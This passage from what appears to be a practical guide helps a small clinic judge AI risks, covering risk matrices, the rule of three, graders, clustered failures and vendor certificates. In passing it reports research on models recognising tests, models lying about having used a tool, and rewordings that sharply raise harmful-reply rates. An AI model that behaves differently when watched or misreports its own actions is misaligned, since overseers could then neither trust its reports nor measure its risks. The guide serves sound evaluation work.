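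Different people can also score the same facts differently. The clinic's billing errors score 5 on money alone and 10 on staff time. The toolkit also counts a rise in complaints of more than 8% as catastrophic. That could mean hundreds more complaints in a government department, but only one more in a clinic that gets 12 a year, so a manager who applied the threshold literally would score billing errors 25.

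The people doing the scoring are also biased. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith et al., 2009) found signs in industry data that people drift towards the middle of the likelihood scale and overstate consequences. At the clinic, this would happen to help, since billing would fall to 4 × 2 = 8 and the records would rise to 2 × 5 = 10. Wall adds that people tend to treat probabilities up to about 5% as zero, which is exactly the range of the toolkit's "rare" band.

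A finished matrix is not easy to read either. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants saw one or two flood risks, either on a matrix or in a short paragraph, and answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix got 7.6 right on average and people with the paragraph got 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, the researchers changed the scale labels from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, because each step stood for a fivefold increase. The average rose from 7.6 to 10.4, and it was still clearly higher when they left out the questions that people could answer by reading the new labels.

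The participants were members of the public looking at risks called A and B, so a practice manager who knows the clinic might do better. Still, these are poor results for a format whose main appeal is that anyone can understand it.

Colour adds its own bias. In *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet about this and related experiments, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people prefer to move risks from one colour to another, and that this preference is strongest among highly numerate people. They recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform. At the clinic, a modest fix that moved billing errors from yellow to green would look like progress, while cutting the chance of losing the records from 1% to 0.1% would change nothing on the grid, even though it would reduce expected loss by $18,000 a year.

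### The case for keeping the matrix

Some people defend matrices despite knowing their limitations. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, lists many of these limitations but argues that matrices add some consistency, keep workshops on track and prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also points out that Cox recommends caution rather than abandoning matrices, and that the example scales in Cox's paper are poorly defined. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep matrices, provided the result informs a decision and doesn't replace it. When practitioners told Bratvold that matrices were good communication tools, Bratvold replied that they lead to "the wrong conversation".

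The discussion is valuable, but it happens before anyone calculates a score. If the lead nurse and the IT contractor argue about whether the agent could wipe the records, both will probably learn something, but they learn nothing more by entering a score afterwards. An organisation can test this by holding the meeting with the score column hidden and revealing it at the end. If the scores would not have changed the conclusions, the organisation can drop them; otherwise, somebody should be able to explain why they are right.

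A shared vocabulary is a weaker argument for using a matrix than it seems. Fixed bands help, and the toolkit is better than a grid that offers only "low", "medium" and "high". But two people can still agree that an event is "rare" when one means a 4% chance and the other 0.01%. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that lists speed and ease of use among the method's strengths, and significant variation between raters among its limitations.

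The remaining argument for a matrix is speed, which matters a great deal to a clinic with 100 hours a year. It could score its six uses in an hour. Wall's alternative for assessing earthquake damage involves cost analysts, actuaries, engineers and a simulation model, none of which the clinic could afford. But a fast ranking is only useful if it improves on the order the clinic already has from screening, and Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Their search is more than a decade old, and a lack of studies doesn't prove that matrices do harm.

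Feedback would help settle the question, but it is hard to get. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) list the lack of objective ways to verify weather warnings among the problems with matrices. Forecasters at least see what the weather does next, so Taggart and Wilke could propose a framework for evaluating the warnings. The clinic will seldom find out whether a "rare" rating was right.

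### Repairing the scores

Logarithmic categories remove much of the squeezing. Levine's *Improving risk matrices* (2012) describes a matrix that uses them. The likelihood bands in the UK's National Risk Register, which Sutherland and colleagues used in their experiments, rise in fivefold steps: under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and over 25%. Three of these fit inside the toolkit's "rare". The clinic's 1% falls on the border between the second and third bands, so the records would score either 10 or 15, while billing would score 10.

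If both scales rise by the same factor at each step, the clinic can add the category numbers, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. For example, each category could be ten times the last. Frequency would run from category 1 (0.001 to 0.01 events a year) to category 6 (100 to 1,000), and loss per event from category 1 ($10 to $100) to category 6 ($1 million to $10 million). Billing errors then score 6 + 1 = 7, and the records score 2 + 6 = 8, so the records correctly come first. Counting events also distinguishes 400 errors a year from one a year, which are both "almost certain" on the toolkit's scale.

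However, a risk that scores one point higher than another may still have the smaller expected loss, because each cell covers a hundredfold range. Only a lead of two points guarantees the order. If the clinic had put the chance of losing the records at 0.9%, that risk would have dropped a category and tied with billing.

Krisper would replace scores with ranges. The assessor estimates a plausible range for each probability and loss, and a computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times to show how likely losses of different sizes are. The clinic can do a crude version by hand. Suppose it expects 300 to 500 billing errors a year at $15 to $25 each, or $4,500 to $12,500 a year. For the records, it thinks the chance is between 0.1% and 3% and the loss between $500,000 and $3 million. Multiplying the two low figures and then the two high ones gives an expected loss of $500 to $90,000.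 The ranges overlap, so the clinic doesn't know which risk costs more on average, but it can see that its estimate for the records is much less certain.

Ranges don't have to be in dollars, so nobody has to put a price on a patient. If the sorter misses between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 of the 60 urgent messages, the clinic can expect between 0.06 and 3 misses a year. Like any estimate, each range needs a note of where it came from.

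A simpler fix is never to give the top severity class a low rating. The lost records would then move from green to yellow whatever their score. The clinic should do this knowingly, because it breaks Cox's conditions, which require green there. Those conditions assume that expected loss is the right measure of risk. Wall argues that a matrix leaves out how the decision-maker feels about the outcomes. A clinic that could not survive a $2 million loss has good reason to fear it more than 250 years of billing errors.

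The rule keeps severe risks on the list but doesn't rank them. The sorter, the scribe, the agent and the chatbot could each contribute to a death, so four of the clinic's six uses would qualify. The rule also gives people a reason to call a catastrophe "major" to avoid the extra work. The clinic can make that harder by having the person who describes the worst outcome choose the severity class before anyone mentions the rule.

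The last fix is to allow "unknown" as an answer for likelihood. *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (2017) makes a broader case for showing the state of knowledge in a risk matrix. The toolkit suggests making up for teams' lack of historical data on AI failures with any existing records, analysis of the model, expert judgement and experiments. The clinic can do little of this, so a likelihood score from 1 to 5 would be a guess for most of its uses of AI.

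An unknown likelihood could be anything from 1 to 5, so the records risk would score between 5 and 25. The clinic can then sort risks of unknown likelihood by severity. The table compares the results for its two risks.

| Scheme | Billing errors | Lost records | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit scores | 10 | 5 | Billing |
| National Risk Register likelihood bands | 10 | 10 or 15 | A tie, or the records |
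| Tenfold categories, added | 7 | 8 | The records, but not safely |
| Loss ranges | $4,500 to $12,500 | $500 to $90,000 | Unclear; the records could cost far more |
| Top severity never low | 10, yellow | 5, raised to yellow | Same colour |
| Likelihood "unknown" | 10 | 5 to 25 | The records, if severity decides |

Even with these repairs, the matrix doesn't show the clinic how to divide its hours. Cox argues that matrix categories can't support that decision, partly because some large risks take much more work to reduce than some small ones.

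A small deployer could sensibly estimate loss ranges where it has records to count from and mark every other risk "unknown". At the clinic, only the billing tool clearly has such records. The other five uses would be "unknown" and keep the order that screening gave them, so the matrix would not change their ranking until the clinic learned more. The clinic should therefore note beside each "unknown" what evidence could replace it. For the sorter, that might be a few hundred reread messages, and for the agent, a log of every change it made to a record last month.

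## Testing a sample of outputs

Suppose the lead nurse checks 300 randomly chosen messages to replace the message sorter's "unknown" likelihood with a measured one. The nurse spends two minutes on each message and agrees with the sorter every time. This takes ten hours, a tenth of the time the clinic sets aside each year for checking AI. Even after this result, the sorter could still be making many mistakes, and the sample gives almost no evidence about missed emergencies.

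### The rule of three

If the sorter gets a fraction p of messages wrong, the chance that it gets any one message right is 1 − p. If its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that it gets n messages in a row right is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. So the nurse can ask how high p would have to be before a clean sample of 300 happened only 5% of the time:

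(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so 300p is about 3 and p is about 1%. This is the upper bound, the highest failure rate consistent with the sample at 95% confidence. For any sample of n cases with no failures, the upper bound is about 3/n, which is why the method is called the "rule of three".

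The rule is well known in medicine, where surgeons may be tempted to call an operation safe because it has caused no disasters so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Even so, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for samples above 30, though at 20 it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%.

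For the clinic's 30,000 messages a year, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Clean messages read | Hours | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a year still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 10 | 1% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 3 |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many hours. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would require reading every message the clinic receives in a year, which would take ten times its whole budget.

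The calculation still works if the sample contains mistakes. With one mistake, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes about 6.3. One mistake in 300 messages therefore gives an upper bound of about 1.6%, and two give about 2.1%.

The bound is an upper limit, but people often use it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can lead to bad decisions later. If the clinic multiplied its bounds by the harm a failure would cause, a tool with 30 clean cases would look ten times as dangerous as one with 300, only because it had been tested less. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several bounds together compounds the pessimism. For example, the sorter's miss rate and the delay in opening the routine pile are unlikely to both be at their worst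 plausible values.

### Missed emergencies in a random sample

About 1 message in 500 is truly urgent, so a random sample of 300 contains 0.6 urgent messages on average and has a 55% chance of containing none (0.998 to the power of 300). A broken sorter that marked every message as routine would be right 499 times out of 500, and it would pass the nurse's ten-hour check 55% of the time.

The 1% bound is correct, but it covers all errors together, so the sorter could miss every urgent message and stay within it. The 60 urgent messages in a year are only 0.2% of the total. A random sample is good at finding common errors, mainly routine messages marked as urgent, which waste nurses' time but harm nobody directly.

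The n in 3/n counts only the cases where the failure in question could have happened. For missed emergencies, n is the number of urgent messages checked. For a scribe that leaves out allergies, n is the number of consultations checked in which somebody mentioned an allergy. An organisation that reports "300 outputs checked, no problems" should be able to say how many of the 300 could have contained the mistake that worries the organisation.

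### Sixty invented emergencies

The clinic can make up for the shortage by writing its own urgent messages. Writing 60 of them takes the nurse and a doctor five hours, at five minutes each. Checking the results takes a few minutes, since the right answer is always "urgent". If the sorter catches all 60, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 5% on its miss rate, or about three missed emergencies a year. That is still uncomfortable, but the test takes half as long as the random sample and checks for the failure that could kill someone.

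The 5% bound holds for real patients only if the invented messages fairly represent the ones patients will send. Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2024) used invented messages in *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*. They wrote 150 based on cases typical of a kidney clinic, two specialists labelled each as non-urgent, urgent or emergent, and ChatGPT-4 then sorted the set twice. Typical cases are the natural ones to write, but they are probably also the easiest to sort. A doctor inventing a message about a heart attack will tend to write "crushing chest pain", while a real patient might ask to move Thursday's appointment and add that their arm has been sore and they feel a bit off.

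Rewording a message can greatly change how a model responds. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. The rewording could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one example, the chance for Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst of the 25 versions. Refusing harmful requests is a different task from sorting patient messages, and a model may well be less sensitive to wording when sorting. But it would be rash to assume that a model that recognises one description of a stroke will recognise them all.

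AI models can also often tell when someone is testing them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified conventional test sets, mostly synthetic ones, as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real conversations. Nobody knows whether a message sorter would behave differently if it recognised a test, but using real messages is an easy precaution. The clinic's staff dealt with about 60 urgent messages last year, and replaying those through the current version tests it on emergencies that patients actually described. These messages don't, however, include emergencies that nobody recognised.

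The test messages should also take the same route as real ones, because the vendor's instructions and filters are part of what the clinic is testing. The nurse can send the messages through the patient portal from a dummy account, after warning whoever watches the urgent pile. A demonstration page might use different instructions and filters.

Researchers face the same trade-off. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, and most used simulated or de-identified messages instead of live ones.

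### Mixing random, stratified and constructed samples

Stratified sampling is a compromise between a random sample and an invented one. It divides the cases into groups and samples some groups more heavily than others. Suppose a search for words such as "chest", "breath", "bleeding" and "overdose" finds 600 of the year's messages, including 50 of the 60 urgent ones. If the nurse reads 300 of the 600, she will see about 25 urgent messages, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random sample of the same size from the whole year. If the sorter caught all 25, the upper bound on its miss rate for urgent messages containing these words is 12%.

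That is weaker than the 5% from the invented messages, but it comes from real patients. The other ten urgent messages are among the 29,400 that contain none of the words, and they are probably the hardest for the sorter too. Staff may know of better groups to sample, such as very short messages, messages in broken English, or messages from parents about a child.

The nurse has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose she finds six errors among 300 messages with the search words and none among 100 of the rest. Pooling the two samples gives 6 errors in 400 messages, or 450 a year. The correct estimate is 2% of the 600 messages with the search words plus 0% of the other 29,400, or 12 errors. The error rate in the larger group is still uncertain, since finding no errors in 100 messages is consistent with a rate of up to 3%, which would mean almost 900 more errors.

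| Sample | Hours | Upper bound if clean | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random messages | 10 | 1% of all messages | Nearly all urgent messages |
| 300 messages with alarming words | 10 | 12% of urgent messages with those words | Emergencies described in other words |
| 60 invented urgent messages | 5 | 5% of urgent messages like these | Emergencies nobody thought to write |

OpenAI divides its own methods in a similar way. It uses targeted tests for rare, severe failures, and representative samples of real traffic for the range of problems that occur at a measurable rate. For the sorter, the invented messages should come first. A small random sample is still worth reading, because it is the only one of the three that can reveal an error nobody had imagined.

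### When to stop

The nurse doesn't need to run all 60 messages if the sorter is bad. A sorter that misses one emergency in five has a 99% chance of missing at least one of the first 20, so she can run 20 first and, if any fail, stop and call the vendor. Planning to stop at a failure doesn't change the bound she gets from a clean run of 60, because a clean run still requires 60 catches in a row.

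She can also stop early because everything looks fine, provided she reports the right upper limit on the miss rate. After twenty clean messages, that limit is 15%, not 5%.

After a miss, the clinic may be tempted to dismiss the message as odd and write a fresh set. Doing this repeatedly makes a poor sorter much more likely to pass. A sorter that misses 5% of emergencies has just under a 5% chance of passing one set of 60, but a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten sets. The clinic should therefore keep every result. One miss in two sets of 60 gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the miss rate, which is lower than the bound from a single clean set. If the vendor says it has corrected the fault, the clinic needs new messages to check that, because the sorter may pass the old ones only because the vendor has seen them.

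### Reviewers who miss errors

The calculation so far assumes that the nurse catches every error. If she catches only 80% of them, the chance that she sees none in n messages is (1 − 0.8p)^n, and the upper bound becomes 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n. With 300 clean messages, the bound is 1.25%, or 375 errors a year. To get back to 1%, she would have to read 375 messages, which would add two and a half hours. In general, the clinic divides the bound by the share of errors the reviewer catches.

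An 80% catch rate may be too optimistic. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service, and 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. All but one sent at least one faulty reply, Medical Economics reported. These results imply a catch rate of roughly 30%, which would raise the bound for 300 messages with no errors found to about 3.3%. However, a nurse checking specifically for mistakes should do better, because the doctors' task was to answer patients.

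Catch rates also depend on the kind of error. In preliminary slides, Judi See, a human factors researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, reports that people's accuracy in inspecting small foil parts ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the defect. The same is surely true of clinical notes, where a reviewer who catches 80% of errors overall might catch very few omissions.

The clinic can estimate what share of errors its reviewer catches by planting some. If a colleague adds ten wrongly sorted messages to the pile and the nurse finds eight, she catches about 80% of errors. Ten is also a small sample, since someone who catches only half of all errors would find eight or more about 5% of the time.

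If the aim is to reduce the upper bound on the error rate, having one reader check more messages is a better use of hours than having a second reader check the same ones. Two readers who each independently catch 80% of errors will together catch 96%. If both read the same 300 messages, the bound is 1.04% and the work takes 20 hours. One reader who spends those 20 hours on 600 messages reduces the bound to 0.63%. A second reader is useful mainly when the first misses a whole type of error. None of this matters for the invented emergencies, because the right answers are known in advance.

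### AI as the grader

An AI model could cheaply read all 30,000 messages and flag the ones that look wrongly sorted, but its own mistakes would affect the measurement. Two figures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of wrongly sorted messages it flags, and specificity is the share of correctly sorted messages it leaves unflagged.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a grader that judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Compared with human labels for 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 87%, and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 97%. Suppose a grader did equally well on the clinic's messages, and the sorter's true error rate is 1%, or 300 messages. The grader would flag about 261 of those errors and about 948 correctly sorted messages,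 so the apparent error rate would be 4%.

A standard formula corrects for this, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the clinic's figures, that correction gives the right answer, 1%. But the specificity is estimated from only 94 human labels, on which the grader made three mistakes. With two mistakes, the corrected rate would have been 2.2%, and with four it would have been slightly below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the bottom of the fraction gets close to zero.

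For failures as rare as the clinic's, a grader is therefore a poor way to measure the error rate but a much better way to find errors. If the nurse read only the 1,209 flagged messages, she would see 261 errors in 40 hours, compared with about 12 if she spent the same time reading messages at random. Forty hours is still a large share of the budget, and the calculation assumes that the grader is as good at spotting missed emergencies as at spotting harmless mix-ups, which nobody has checked. A grader built on the same underlying model as the sorter could easily misread the same messages.

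The nurse should judge each message before she sees the grader's verdict, because people who see a verdict first tend to agree with it. Sending patient messages to a second AI company is also a new use of AI, so it needs its own line on the clinic's list.

### Failures that come together

The rule of three assumes that each case is an independent draw. Test cases seldom are, because people write them in groups of similar ones. If the clinic's 60 emergencies are 12 situations worded five ways each, a sorter that misses one version of a situation may miss the other four too, so the test gives the clinic less evidence than 60 independent cases would.

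Statisticians handle this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. The number of cases in each family is m, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of five and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 60 messages count as only 20 independent ones and the bound rises from 5% to 15%. If ρ is 1, each family counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, and the 12 families give a bound of about 25%.

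Repeated answers to the same prompt can add much less information than their number suggests. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers by putting 120 prompts to AI models 20 times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt (ρ) was only 0.258, but with 20 answers per prompt the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Similarly, running the clinic's 60 messages five times each wouldn't produce 300 independent cases, but it would be useful for checking how often the sorter gives different results for the same message.

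*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that plugging an effective sample size into the usual formulas is only a rough approximation. If every message passes, the clinic also has to guess ρ, because there is no variation from which to estimate it. It is better to write 60 different situations from the start, with a different person writing each batch.

Failures can also cluster in time. Suppose a bad update breaks the sorter for two weeks in November. If the nurse read all 300 of her messages in one week in March, she would miss it. If she reads six a week all year, taking 12 minutes each week, about 12 of them will come from those two weeks. The total time is still about ten hours, and the bound for an average week is no worse.

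Clustering is nearly the whole problem with sampling the agent's work. The IT contractor could check 300 of the agent's ordinary changes to appointments, find nothing wrong, and conclude that fewer than 1% of such changes are faulty. But a sample of ordinary changes would not include wiping the patient records, a single event that would affect every record at once.

### Testing again after an update

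A bound applies to the version the clinic tested. If 60 messages pass in January and 60 different ones pass in June, the clinic can combine the results and claim a bound of 2.5%, but only if the sorter's underlying software has not changed.

A model's behaviour can change a lot between versions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's chat models, such as lying about having used a tool. When GPT-5.4 replaced its predecessor, the rates for 11 of the 20 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Some of those changes were improvements, but a customer couldn't have known which.

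Since the clinic can't rely on hearing about updates, it needs a quick test on a fixed schedule. Sending the sorter 20 of the invented emergencies on the first Monday of each month would take perhaps a quarter of an hour, or three hours a year. If an update made the sorter miss one emergency in five, the next monthly test would have a 99% chance of showing it. The chance is 64% if the miss rate rises to 5%, and 18% if it rises to 1%. The monthly test would therefore probably reveal a sudden, large drop in performance, but it is no use for detecting a slow decline. The clinic would run the full 60 after announced updates and in any month when one of the 20 fails. A year of monthly tests doesn't amount to a sample of 240, because the same 20 messages are used each time.

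### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate failure rates far below what plain sampling can measure. The best-known method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic. An AI model's answers to the same question vary, so a question that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries will almost certainly pass a single test. Angell and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was made once. When each was made 10,000 times, 74% got at least one harmful reply.

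Jones and colleagues measure that probability for every question in a test set. They plot the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, against how rare such questions are, and find that the points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse settings, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

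The forecast depends on the test questions being drawn from the same mix as the real ones. If a rare kind of input is missing from the test, the forecast can be too low. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports that this happened on real user prompts marked as toxic, for all eleven language models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. The paper proposes retraining the model so that its worst cases become easier to predict. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in the two main experiments, but only someone who can train the model can do it.

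Other methods need access to the model's internals, which the clinic does not have for any of its tools. Angell and colleagues build a deliberately unsafe version of a model, in which harmful answers are common, and then correct mathematically for the difference. They can estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, where brute-force sampling would take 10 to 20 times as many. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate chances between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but they use the internal activations of very small models, with one to four layers.

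OpenAI's approach is simpler. It takes real conversations from an earlier model, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts the failures to forecast how often they will occur after release. Williams and colleagues compared such forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change, though they beat that assumption for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates really changed. OpenAI says the method can't measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

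Outsiders can do a rougher version of this with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from a public collection, and their estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for failures connected with agents as for other failures, so this method helps least with the clinic's agent.

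In principle, the clinic could try the method of Jones and colleagues on its sorter. It would need either the vendor's permission to run 100 urgent messages 100 times each, or a sorter that shows a confidence score. Even then, the clinic couldn't use a forecast that is often wrong by a factor of ten to distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000. The confidence scores themselves might be more useful. If the sorter marked an invented stroke message "urgent" but gave it only a 52% chance of being urgent, the clinic would learn that the sorter had nearly missed it, which a simple pass would hide, and could write more messages like it.

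Replaying old messages is the easiest idea for a small organisation to borrow, if the vendor offers a test copy of the new version. The clinic receives about 2,500 messages a month. It could run last month's through both versions and have the nurse read only those the two versions sort differently. If that were 2% of them, the nurse would have 50 to read, which would take under two hours. The comparison can't find mistakes that both versions make, and a month contains only about five real emergencies, so the clinic should also test last year's 60 urgent messages.

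## Relying on vendors' reports and certificates

The sorter's vendor sees far more urgent messages than the clinic does, so a clinic that could trust the vendor's findings could skip much of its own testing. Vendors are usually happy to supply documents, and many display certification badges on their websites. Most of these badges cover how the company handles data, and hardly any would show how often the sorter misses a heart attack.

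Vendors' reports and certificates are attestations, statements by a vendor or an auditor that a product or company meets stated criteria. A buyer needs to know what the criteria were and whether anybody checked that they were met.

### What each document covers

The document a small buyer will see most often is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. Its rules come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that a certified public accountant (CPA) examines the controls a company applies to its customers' data. The examination can cover any or all of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, says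 a SOC 2 is not a certification, because a badge implies that every company with one has done the same things. The useful part is the report itself, which describes the controls and gives the CPA's opinion of them.

According to BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance*, a SOC 2 Type I report assesses controls at a single point in time, while a Type II report assesses how well they worked over a period, typically several months. Type II is much stronger evidence, but a report covering January to June provides no evidence about an update in September.

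In a SOC 2 report, "processing integrity" mostly concerns whether a system processes data completely and as intended, though a buyer could easily mistake it for accuracy. A message sorter could put every message in the pile its model chose, on time and without losing any, even if the model chose wrongly. The AICPA has proposed new criteria that deal with AI more directly, including model monitoring, prompt manipulation and automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). They would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, so for now a buyer shouldn't assume that a SOC 2 report covers any of these topics.

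ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation runs its AI work. Outside bodies certify companies against it, and EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for those bodies. A vendor can deserve the certificate and still sell a poor AI tool, because the certificate covers how the company manages its AI work, not how well each product performs.

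A newer scheme, AIUC-1, does test products. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures AI agents. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, examines it in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The scheme has more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps the vendor fix any gaps, then tests the product for problems such as invented answers, leaked data and unsafe actions, before an audit determines whether the vendor meets the standard.

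In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The scheme is still in a pilot phase, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. A vendor that offers the clinic this certificate now is either in the pilot or confusing it with AIUC-1 on its own.

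CFO Dive reports that an AIUC-1 evaluation put one of the accounting firm KPMG's agents, which interviews staff by voice, through more than 900 technical tests without revealing any critical or major vulnerability. This doesn't justify using the rule of three to put the agent's failure rate below a third of 1%, because the tests cover several different kinds of failure, and an agent can fail some tests without having a "major" vulnerability. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli says that the certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

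AIUC also has an unusual number of roles, since it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that failures of certified agents would cost the company money through its insurance. That gives AIUC a real incentive to prevent failures, but only those that lead to a claim. AIUC would lose no money if a patient died after a missed message and nobody connected the death to the sorter.

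Model cards and system cards come from the companies that develop the underlying models. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents giving a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. System cards for large language models are often much longer and describe the tests the developer ran before release. The clinic's scribe may run on a model with an excellent card, but that card can't cover the instructions and filters the scribe's vendor has added.

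The EU's AI Act goes further, at least on paper. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use, including the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. CV screening counts as high-risk, but the July 2026 amendments postponed the duty for such systems until December 2027. Providers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to confirm the figures. A clinic outside Europe can still ask for the document, since a vendor that sells in the EU will have to write it anyway.

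| Document | Who vouches for it | What it is evidence of | Evidence on missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | A CPA | Data controls at one point in time | None |
| SOC 2 Type II | A CPA | Data controls over several months | None, or very little |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | How the company manages its AI work | Indirect |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC and an auditor | Controls and behaviour of one chosen agent | Only if somebody tested for them |
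| Model or system card | The model's developer | The underlying model, before release | Little; it doesn't cover the vendor's product |
| EU instructions for use | The provider | The product's stated accuracy and limits | Some, on the provider's own test cases |

The first three rows are evidence about a company's processes, which matter to the clinic because nearly all its uses of AI involve personal data. A vendor with good processes is also more likely to notice a fault and tell its customers. But the clinic can't infer from good processes how often a product fails, and even a product's results on the vendor's cases may not hold for the clinic's patients.

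### How far a certificate should move a buyer

Suppose 80 of every 100 vendors are sound, meaning they protect data properly, and 90% of the sound vendors hold a certificate. If 60% of the unsound vendors hold it too, there are 72 sound holders and 12 unsound ones, so 86% of holders are sound. Seeing the certificate therefore raises the clinic's estimate that a vendor is sound by only six points, from 80%. If the certificate were hard to get and only 10% of unsound vendors held it, 72 of 74 holders would be sound, or 97%.

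The calculation also works for vendors without a certificate:

| Share of unsound vendors that hold it | Chance that a holder is sound | Chance that a vendor without it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 86% | 50% |
| 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 10% | 97% | 31% |

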